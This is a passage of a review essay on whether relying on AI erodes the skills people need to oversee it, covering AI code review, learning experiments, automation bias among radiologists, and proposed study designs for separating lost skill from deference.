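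Records from real projects also show that developers do not accept everything an AI reviewer suggests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. The AI figure is much lower than the 89% in Tufano's experiment, but reviewers there only had to leave a comment in a review, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the program. The low figure may mean that developers judge the suggestions carefully, or that they have learned to ignore most of them, in which case they will miss some correct warnings too.

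In the same analysis, AI reviewers' comments were almost entirely about defects and improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge. If an AI takes over most reviews, junior programmers may lose some of the teaching they get from human reviewers, even if the AI catches just as many bugs.

### What engineers say about their own skills

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. Some feared losing the deeper skills needed for "both writing and critiquing code". The company calls this the "paradox of supervision", since people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it.

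The engineers' explanation resembles Shen and Tamkin's. One said that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code unrelated to the solution and so learn how the whole system works, and that this happens less with Claude because it goes straight to the problem. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. A senior engineer said he mostly used AI when he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had gained by learning to program "the hard way". He thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

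Other staff disagreed. One said "I don't worry too much about skill erosion", because he still had to think problems through when using Claude and could test ideas faster. Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third objected to the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will one day go back to the way it was. Outside Anthropic, developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) were similarly divided. One warned that people accept code if it works, while another used an assistant to look up security topics he knew little about.

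These accounts show how skill might fade, but they are weak evidence that it has. The survey was not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company whose product they were discussing, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. Nobody tested their skills. The airline pilots in Gillen's study rated their own flying higher than their test results warranted, so engineers who believe they have kept their skills may also be wrong. Those who believe their skills have declined may only be noticing that they work more slowly without Claude.

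Anthropic's records of how staff used Claude Code, its coding agent, show more clearly that they were getting less hands-on practice with each task. Between February and August 2025, the agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Some engineers responded by occasionally doing a task themselves even when they knew Claude could do it.

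One engineer admitted that his skills were fading but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". That is reasonable for someone who once had them, although the accountants who lost their software needed about two years to regain theirs. A programmer who has worked with AI agents from the start would have no earlier skills to regain.

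## Does AI help weaken people's own reasoning and analysis?

Many people who check an AI's work never look at code. A manager checking an AI's summary of a report or its estimate of a project's cost relies on more general abilities, such as following an argument, working with numbers and judging whether a claim is true.

Surveys offer only weak evidence that AI erodes people's reasoning and analysis. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Gerlich that links AI use to weaker critical thinking, and one by Lee and others in which office workers reported less mental effort when they used AI. Liu and colleagues note that such evidence is mostly correlational. People who dislike mental effort may use AI more often, and someone who puts less effort into a task has not necessarily become worse at it. Experiments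 that randomly assign who gets AI, then test everyone without it, are more informative.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone saw 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and pay did not depend on the results.

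On the last three problems, people who had lost access to the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

That figure is unreliable because the researchers removed weak participants mostly from the group that worked without AI. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this check by asking it for answers. The final results left out 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. If everyone excluded had solved none of the last three problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who struggled with the first 12 problems would probably not have solved many of the last three.

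Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to fix this flaw. Everyone began with three easy problems without help. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them, and this time left out about 12% of each group. People working alone also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which they lost when the other group lost the assistant. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36).

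The last three problems were the same in both experiments, so comparing scores on them helps explain why the effect shrank. People who worked alone scored about the same both times, while the average for those who had lost the assistant rose from 57% to 71%. We would expect this if the second experiment had removed weak participants whom the first had left in the AI group. The three opening problems may also have helped the AI users by making them do some fractions unaided, and part of the change could be chance.

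Even 0.20 may be slightly too high, because the instructions encouraged only the people working alone to use pen and paper and to take their time. People who already have paper out will find the last three problems easier, regardless of how AI affects reasoning.

The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 201 people. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how one author would respond to the other. In one question, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow commuters down, and the reader has to recognize her critics' likely objection, that she considered only the first year. This task is much closer to reviewing an AI's report than solving fraction problems is. People who had used the assistant for five questions answered 76% of the last three correctly, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, but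 with fewer than 90 people in each group, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

### Unable or unwilling?

Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up more easily, but their evidence is uneven. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the last three problems, compared with 11% for the others, but the faulty exclusions affect this comparison too. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the reading experiment, they were 8% and 1%. This difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 20 skipped questions against two or three. The researchers counted any answer given in less than five seconds as a skip.

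The fraction experiments counted skipped problems as wrong, so skipping made people look less able. In the second experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may have been unwillingness to try. Adults do not forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes, and these participants had little reason to keep trying once their assistant was taken away, while a professional who has to answer for her work has more.

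At the end of the second experiment, the AI users reported how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI users | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worse than those who asked for hints, which suggests that hints are less harmful, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who made each choice. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89% of the problems (last row), compared with 77% for people who never had it. Both groups worked without help, so the 12-point difference must come mainly from the kind of people who choose to ignore an assistant. That difference is as large as the gap between people who asked for answers and those who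 never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, but those were too few and too easy to reveal much about ability or motivation.

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that people do somewhat worse immediately after AI help. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts. They also cannot show whether it grows with months of use.

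### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without computers or notes. Each exam problem resembled one they had practised, and both practice and exam counted towards their grades.

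The researchers divided about 50 classes into three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor based on the same model that was also given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

Pupils who used the chatbot had practice scores 48% higher than pupils who had only books, and those who used the tutor had practice scores 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils with only books, while the tutor group did about as well as them. These percentages are relative to low scores, which an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports in full.

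| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot therefore lowered pupils' exam scores by about five marks out of 100, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as in Liu's second fraction experiment. The margin of error runs from about one mark to ten. The tutor's result is more precise and rules out a loss or gain of more than about three marks. The tutor avoided the harm, but its pupils did no better on the exam despite scoring more than twice as well in practice.

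Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the chatbot's effect. The first is that it taught pupils wrong methods. Pupils most often asked it "What is the answer?", and when the researchers put that question to it repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. The second is that pupils used it as a crutch instead of engaging with the problems. The evidence favours the second explanation. When the chatbot's reasoning about a practice problem tended to be wrong, its users did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. Liu's assistant also left people with lower scores, even though it had the correct solutions.

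The chatbot's mistakes did lower pupils' scores during practice. Its users scored an estimated 36 marks out of 100 higher than pupils who had only books on problems it always solved correctly, but about nine marks lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. They often accepted wrong answers to problems that pupils without the chatbot could partly solve. We can't tell whether they lacked the knowledge to spot the mistakes or didn't check.

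The pupils also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better.

Like the 15-minute fractions experiment, this one measures immediate learning, because the exam came right after the practice. But each session covered a new part of the curriculum and real grades were at stake, so it is better evidence of never-skilling.

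### Telling real news from fake

Only one of these studies tested error detection directly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people, in three sessions over four weeks, to tell real news pictures and headlines from AI-generated ones.

In each session, participants first judged four items, two real and two fake, on their own. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those items again and then judged four new ones without help.

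While people were using the chatbot, it raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and those who had been wrong at first changed their answer in 81% of conversations. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in the fourth week than in the first session.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* inaccurately describes this as a decline from "before the study started". Both tests being compared came just after people had used the chatbot. The tests at the start of each session, before anyone had used it that day, showed a smaller fall of 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

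Almost all the decline in accuracy at the end of the sessions came from fake items. On the fitted trend, people's accuracy on fakes fell by about 26 points over the month, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed. Because hits fell and false alarms hardly changed, d′, which measures how well people can tell fake news from real, was lower by the last session.

It is much less certain that AI caused this, because the study had no comparison group that did the same task for a month without a chatbot. People may have become bored, particularly at the end of a 40-minute session they had already done twice. The later fakes may also have been harder, since the whole study used only 49 items. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have contributed and that a comparison group would help establish the reason. They also note that people seemed to recover between sessions. That recovery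 fits temporary dependence or tiredness better than lost skill.

The study gives better evidence that people failed to learn. After a dozen conversations in which a chatbot explained why stories were real or fake, they were no better at judging new ones. The study does not show whether they would have noticed the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had removed the six items the chatbot got wrong in testing.

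### When AI help improved later work

Other experiments found that using AI improved people's later work without it. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with more than 7,000 participants in total. Everyone tried to improve a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as making a text easy to skim. In the first experiment, some people then practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. Others practised alone, and a third group did not practise. Finally, everyone tried to improve a new letter without AI.

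People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations at first and 0.41 the next day. The AI group had learned more despite typing only about a quarter as much during practice. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, almost two-thirds predicted the opposite result.

In the second experiment, practice with the AI tool also helped more than personal feedback from professional editors, by 0.20 standard deviations. The third experiment suggests that seeing a good example was enough to produce the benefit. People who only read a letter that the AI had improved, with no chance to edit it, did as well on the test as people who had practised with the tool, and much better than people who had practised alone.

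The benefit for readers of the letters is smaller than these figures suggest. An AI model produced the main scores by grading letters on the same five principles the tool applied. Its grades agreed fairly well with human ratings. But when other people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked applicants who had practised with AI 54% of the time and those who had practised alone 50% of the time. They showed no preference between applicants who had learned from AI and those who had learned from editors.

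To improve a bad letter, participants had to notice what was wrong with it, as people do when overseeing AI. The test was easier than oversight usually is, because participants knew that the letter was bad and had just learned what to look for.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a longer-lasting benefit. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay in supervised sessions, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on later tests, and the gain was still there after a week. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

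### Customer service during outages

The longest-running evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-service workers at a large software company as it introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. With the system, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more.

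The system sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, so the researchers could see how workers managed without it. Chats during these outages were shorter than before the company introduced AI, the opposite of what we would expect if workers had come to depend on its suggestions. Workers who had used the system for three months were clearly faster during outages than before they had AI, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster.

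Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning sped up the most during outages, and those who had often ignored them did not speed up at all. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, the people who relied on AI for answers did worst. Both findings have the same weakness, because people chose how much to rely on AI.

These results call for caution because outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the estimates are imprecise. Chats were 15 to 25% shorter during outages and only 10 to 15% shorter when the AI was working. People are unlikely to be faster without the AI's help than with it, so the outages probably coincided with easier chats. The researchers also had no record of whether workers solved the customer's problem during an outage, so shorter chats don't necessarily mean that workers did well.

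The result is still evidence that regular AI use does not always make people helpless without it. It is weaker evidence on whether they could catch the AI's errors. While the AI was working, the quality of the most experienced employees' chats fell slightly, yet they followed its suggestions more and more often. They may have been deferring to advice worse than their own judgement.

### What separates harm from benefit

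In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) compares the Turkish school with the customer-service company and suggests that the outcome depends on what people do with the AI's advice. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has tested the two situations against each other. The experiments also differ in several ways.

| Study | What the AI provided | When the unaided test came | Effect on unaided work |
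|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Answers on request | Immediately | 0.20 standard deviations worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Answers, often wrong | Same session | About 0.2 worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Same session | No clear difference |
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | An improved letter | Immediately and a day later | 0.38 and 0.41 better |
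| Contractor and Reyes | General help with study and writing | Immediately and a week later | 0.25 better |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | During outages, over several months | Faster chats, quality unknown |

In maths, it seems to matter whether people attempt the problem themselves. Pupils could skip the attempt by asking the chatbot for the answer, while the tutor gave them hints and left them to finish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and others in which students benefited from trying maths problems before they saw an AI's answers. In the movement experiments, learners also did best when they guessed their error before hearing the result. The customer-service workers kept practising too. They ran every conversation themselves, used 38% of the suggestions on average, and got no suggestions in about a third of their chats.

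The people who only read an improved cover letter are an exception, because they learned without attempting the practice task. Lira and colleagues explain that the finished letter shows the method. A reader can see that it is shorter and uses a list, and can do the same with the next one. They doubt that examples would work as well in maths or programming, where the result often does not reveal the process. For instance, the answer to the fraction problem above, 11/20, does not show how to reach it. The same reasoning may explain why the news chatbot taught so little, since learning that a web search found no trace of one story does not help anyone judge a different picture.

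The effect also depends on what the AI replaces. In the fraction experiments, people working alone saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they got useful practice that AI users could skip. People who practised writing cover letters alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all, so AI users lost little of value by missing that practice. Contractor and Reyes's students had the AI do some of the writing and spent the time finding information, which probably helped them more on a test of what they knew. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, had the AI handle the errors that would have taught them the new library.

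Delaying the test can also change the result, because tiredness or irritation at losing a tool has time to pass. But delay does not always remove the harm. In the news study, the same people showed a clear decline just after using the chatbot and an uncertain one two weeks later. That might suggest the harm is mostly temporary, especially as the benefits for writing and essay research lasted a day and a week. However, Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework had lasting losses.

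A junior lawyer who approves contracts drafted by AI would work under some of the conditions that help people's reasoning and some that harm it. Good drafts would show her which clauses a contract usually contains, just as the improved letters showed people how to present an application, and that might help her notice when one is missing. But the drafts would not show her how to work out which unusual clauses a particular client needs.

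## When overseers miss AI errors, is lost skill the cause?

Most of the studies of pilots, doctors, programmers and students tested people with the automation switched off, but overseers usually work with it on and have to notice its mistakes. Getting worse at unaided work therefore matters for oversight only if catching the AI's errors takes the same skills. People whose skills are intact also miss errors, sometimes in their first hour with a system, so a missed error does not show that anyone has lost a skill.

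### Experts who follow wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice or missing problems it didn't flag. Complacency means monitoring a machine too loosely, and it appears when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for attention. The researchers found both problems in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Lack of skill is therefore not the only cause of either problem.

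*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

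| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even radiologists with a decade of practice misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI system gave wrong advice. They had only just started using the system, so it cannot have eroded their skill.

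The fall from about 80% to 20% may overstate the harm, however, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. Some of the gap may come from right advice raising the first figure rather than wrong advice lowering the second. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tested people working alone, on a set of questions where an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's top two answers were correct on 60.9% of the questions it had got right and 24.6% of those it had got wrong, a gap of 36 points. People working alone scored 43.5% and 19.3% on the same two sets, so the questions the AI got wrong were harder for people too. The paper calls the pattern overreliance because the help made a clear difference only when the AI was right. That may be so, but the help did not lower people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

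Sánchez describes a breast-screening experiment in which AI errors did harm readers' performance. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They had found many of these cancers unaided, so they had the skill but did not use it. The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but it is still the closest medicine has come to testing whether doctors overlook polyps that colonoscopy software leaves unmarked.

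People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount. People who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by it. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received some wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

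*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls automatic endorsement of AI output the dominant failure of teams that combine people with AI. Experiments like those above show that deference is enough to make experts miss errors. But they are too short for skills to fade, so they could hardly have identified lost skill as a cause, and they can't measure how much it would add to the problem after years of use.

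### Losing track of the task

An overseer can also miss an error because she has lost track of the situation. In a 1995 experiment that Gan and Gan cite, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Someone who is monitoring can miss information she would have to look for, and results of decisions she would see, if she were navigating herself.

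This kind of failure can happen on an expert's first day with an automated system. It matters most when a person has to take over from the system. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over as a separate task from judging individual outputs, and argue that a safe handover depends on situation awareness.

Giving people time to catch up can show whether they missed an error because they had lost track of the situation or because they had lost skill. If a navigator performs as well as before once she has looked at the chart, she had only lost track of her position. If she has all the information and time she needs but still can't make sense of the situation, lost skill is a more likely explanation.

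### Does expertise help people catch AI errors?

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others when the AI was wrong. The very experienced group had only five people, but other medical experiments found a similar pattern.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate. Each resident saw one version at random, so harder cases cannot explain lower scores with wrong estimates. The ten early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. The ten advanced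 residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, scored nearly the same with both (90.7% and 89.3%).

The advanced residents seem to have recognised the bad estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. But the errors were large, with the wrong estimates differing from the sound ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions instead of judging images for themselves. Even the advanced residents might have missed subtler errors.

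In a study of brain scans, experience seems to have protected readers from AI errors, even though it gave them no visible advantage when they worked alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings, and moderately experienced readers did so in 60.0%. With the AI's false marks on the screen, the rate fell to 23.3% for the inexperienced readers and 46.7% for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 63.3% for the very experienced.

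All three groups would have seemed equally fit to oversee the AI in an unaided test on those scans. The veterans may have trusted their own judgement more, or known how often harmless features look like aneurysms. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting or stubborn person could account for much of the difference.

Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts caught only 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, a d′ of about 1.1. We can't tell how much their expertise helped because no novices took the same test.

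*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people who use AI to write code from plain-language requests. About 45% of the professional developers said they always checked the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked were non-developers, who also more often gave up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code. But the survey results on checking only cover how often people say they do it, and someone who always checks can still miss errors.

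Researchers who use AI in their work tend to believe that expertise is essential. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review, found that the competency studies named most often was subject knowledge combined with the ability to oversee AI output. For example, in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), an AI repeating a published genetics analysis ran it on reduced datasets, which produced statistically meaningless results, and chose unsuitable statistical tests until a biologist corrected it. According to the paper, several such errors would probably have passed as valid without an expert. That seems likely, but nobody tested it by giving the same output to a non-expert.

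The medical experiments are fairly good evidence that people who have not yet learned a job follow wrong advice more often, which supports the worry about never-skilling. They are less direct evidence about deskilling, because a veteran who has lost some of her skill is not a beginner again. She may still be confident enough to overrule a machine, which would help if her judgement were still sound and do harm if it were not. Senior people also differ from juniors in authority and in how they were selected, and none of these experiments separated those differences from skill.

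### Does checking require the skill of doing?

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced. Few people could find two numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 times 97 equals 8,633. A customer who can't program can still see from her bank statement that the billing software charged her twice.

Evidence can serve the same purpose when there is nothing to calculate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged factual claims with various kinds of AI help. When people saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims it misjudged, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not mislead them. Help that included a verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right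 but lowered it when the AI was wrong. How well people used AI output therefore depended heavily on its form, which has nothing to do with loss of skill.

The opposing argument is that people learn to recognize errors by making and fixing them. A programmer who has spent twenty minutes tracing a bug to a missing "await" will probably notice the same omission in someone else's code. That may be why the programmers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind on debugging questions. Bainbridge's plant operators likewise needed experience running the process to know whether a strange reading came from a fault.

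Sánchez offers, as an untested hypothesis, a way to reconcile the two arguments. A doctor can easily check a box drawn around a possible polyp, because she only has to look inside it. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes more work, because she has to go through much the same reasoning as if she were making the diagnosis herself. On this view, people need the skill to do the task themselves when there is no quicker way to check an answer.

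Even where a shortcut exists, it may check only part of the work. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that both numbers are factors of 8,633, but not that the list of factors is complete. For that, a person has to know that neither number can be divided further. Similarly, a billing program can pass every test and still charge people twice if nobody thought to test for double charges. A reviewer who checks only the clauses in a contract can also miss one that was left out.

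The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the planted errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it failed to report something that was. If people learn what ought to be present by doing a job, losing that experience should weaken their ability to catch omissions most, and their ability to catch false claims that anyone can look up least. This is an inference from how the tasks differ. A direct test would have to compare how well people with more and less recent practice catch both kinds of error.

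Losing a skill may also lead people to defer to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more often as its output becomes harder to verify. Verifying it is harder for people who have forgotten how to do the work.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why overseers miss errors, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without an AI for six months. Everyone would then read new scans with the AI off, with it on and right, and with it on and wrong. Each scan would appear in all three conditions, for different readers, so the scans the AI got wrong would be no harder than the others. Radiologists who had worked without the AI would need a short introduction to it before reading these scans.

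The table shows invented scores for the radiologists who worked without AI, followed by four results that the AI users might produce.

| Radiologists | AI off | AI on and right | AI on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| AI users who have become more deferential | 75% | 92% | 45% |
| AI users who have lost skill | 60% | 90% | 45% |
| AI users who have lost skill and become more deferential | 60% | 90% | 30% |
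| AI users who do worse only on their own | 60% | 90% | 60% |

If the AI users score lower only when the AI is wrong, the cause is deference, meaning they can still read scans as well as before but have stopped relying on their own reading.

If the radiologists' scores fall both when the AI is off and when it is wrong, they have probably lost skill. In the example, both scores fall by 15 points. Wrong advice lowers these radiologists' scores by 15 points compared with working alone, the same drop as for radiologists who never used AI, so lost skill is enough to explain the extra errors they miss. Their hospital would see no sign of the lost skill as long as the AI was right.

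When the AI users have both lost skill and become more deferential, they score 30 points lower with wrong advice than when working alone. They start from a lower level than other people and also drop further.

In the last row, radiologists do worse by themselves but catch the AI's errors as well as anyone, perhaps because a mark in the wrong place gives them something specific to dispute. This pattern would mean that weaker unaided skill does not always lead to weaker oversight. The Polish doctors who found fewer adenomas on days without AI might belong in this row, since nobody tested whether they could find polyps the software had missed.

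A fall in all three conditions would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the AI users were tired of the test or had become careless about the work in general.

The two conditions with the AI on need to be interpreted together because a test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues. Rewarding people just for agreeing with the AI would also be a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, presented in four different ways. The share of sound decisions to follow or overrule the advice rose from 61.8% with the simplest presentation to 66.9% with the fullest. But people had only become more willing to follow the AI, which helps when it is usually right, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. Across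 the whole experiment, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they distinguished the two poorly (d′ of 0.3).

Gan and Gan propose a further check that uses ordinary cases. If a reviewer and an automated checker use independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d′ scores. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach the square root of 1.645² + 2.5², or about 2.99. If the reviewer scores lower than that when she uses the checker, either their evidence overlaps or she is making poor use of the evidence from one of them, for instance by deferring to the checker. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would still need cases in which the checker is wrong.

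The three conditions also leave some causes untested. A low score with the AI off might reflect poor effort or a habit of waiting for prompts. Both could pass within days, so the researchers should repeat that part of the test after people have had time to adjust. Separate scans cannot reveal a loss of situation awareness, because everybody starts each one afresh. To measure that, the researchers would interrupt a continuous task, ask people to take over, and give half of them time to catch up first.

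### The closest existing studies

Several studies contain part of this design. Laboratory experiments have usually included wrong AI advice but not months of AI use, while studies in working hospitals have included the months of use but not the wrong advice.

| Study | Months of AI use | AI off | AI right and wrong tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | No | No | Yes |
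| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, written cases | No | No | Yes |
| Nine readers, brain aneurysms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten British readers, breast screening | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies | Yes, but not assigned at random | Yes | No |
| Gan and Gan's proposed trial | Yes, assigned at random | Yes | No |

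Of the laboratory studies, the aneurysm and breast-screening experiments come closest to answering this question, because they tested the same people with and without the AI and included its errors. Repeating either experiment with the same readers before and after a year of routine AI use would show whether the gap between their performance with and without the AI grows. It would also need a comparison group that didn't routinely use AI that year, since readers also improve with time.

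Gan and Gan propose a trial with the random assignment that the hospital studies lack. Teams would receive an automated checker in random order, so at any moment some would have used it longer than others. The researchers would measure everyone's expertise beforehand and later test them with the checker removed. The plan does not include a separate test in which the checker gives wrong answers, but the researchers could add one by planting errors.

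Gan and Gan also suggest randomly assigning some people to training that replaces the practice they have lost. This would help with the hardest case to interpret, where lost skill has made people more deferential. If the training restored both their unaided scores and their ability to catch the checker's mistakes, lost skill would be the likely cause of the missed errors. If they read well on their own again but kept accepting the checker's wrong answers, more practice would not be enough to fix their oversight.

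## If automated checks improve, can human skill be allowed to decline?

The purpose of oversight is to stop errors. If an automated checker catches more errors than people have stopped catching, the system as a whole has improved, and an organisation might reasonably accept that its human overseers are less practised.

### The case for letting skill go

Workplace results support this argument. American veterans' hospitals found more adenomas after they received colonoscopy software, even if their doctors became worse at finding them unaided. Flying became safer during the decades when pilots flew less by hand.

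Keeping people in practice also has a drawback. A doctor who switches the software off to stay sharp is less likely to find a small adenoma in that patient. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) include this drawback in an economic model in *Managing the Human Fallback*. In their model, when a worker is worse at a task than the AI, involving her more lowers the firm's output that day. They also cite a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and others found that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone, especially when the AI is stronger. A person who overrules a better machine adds errors, so on this view there is little point in keeping her involved.

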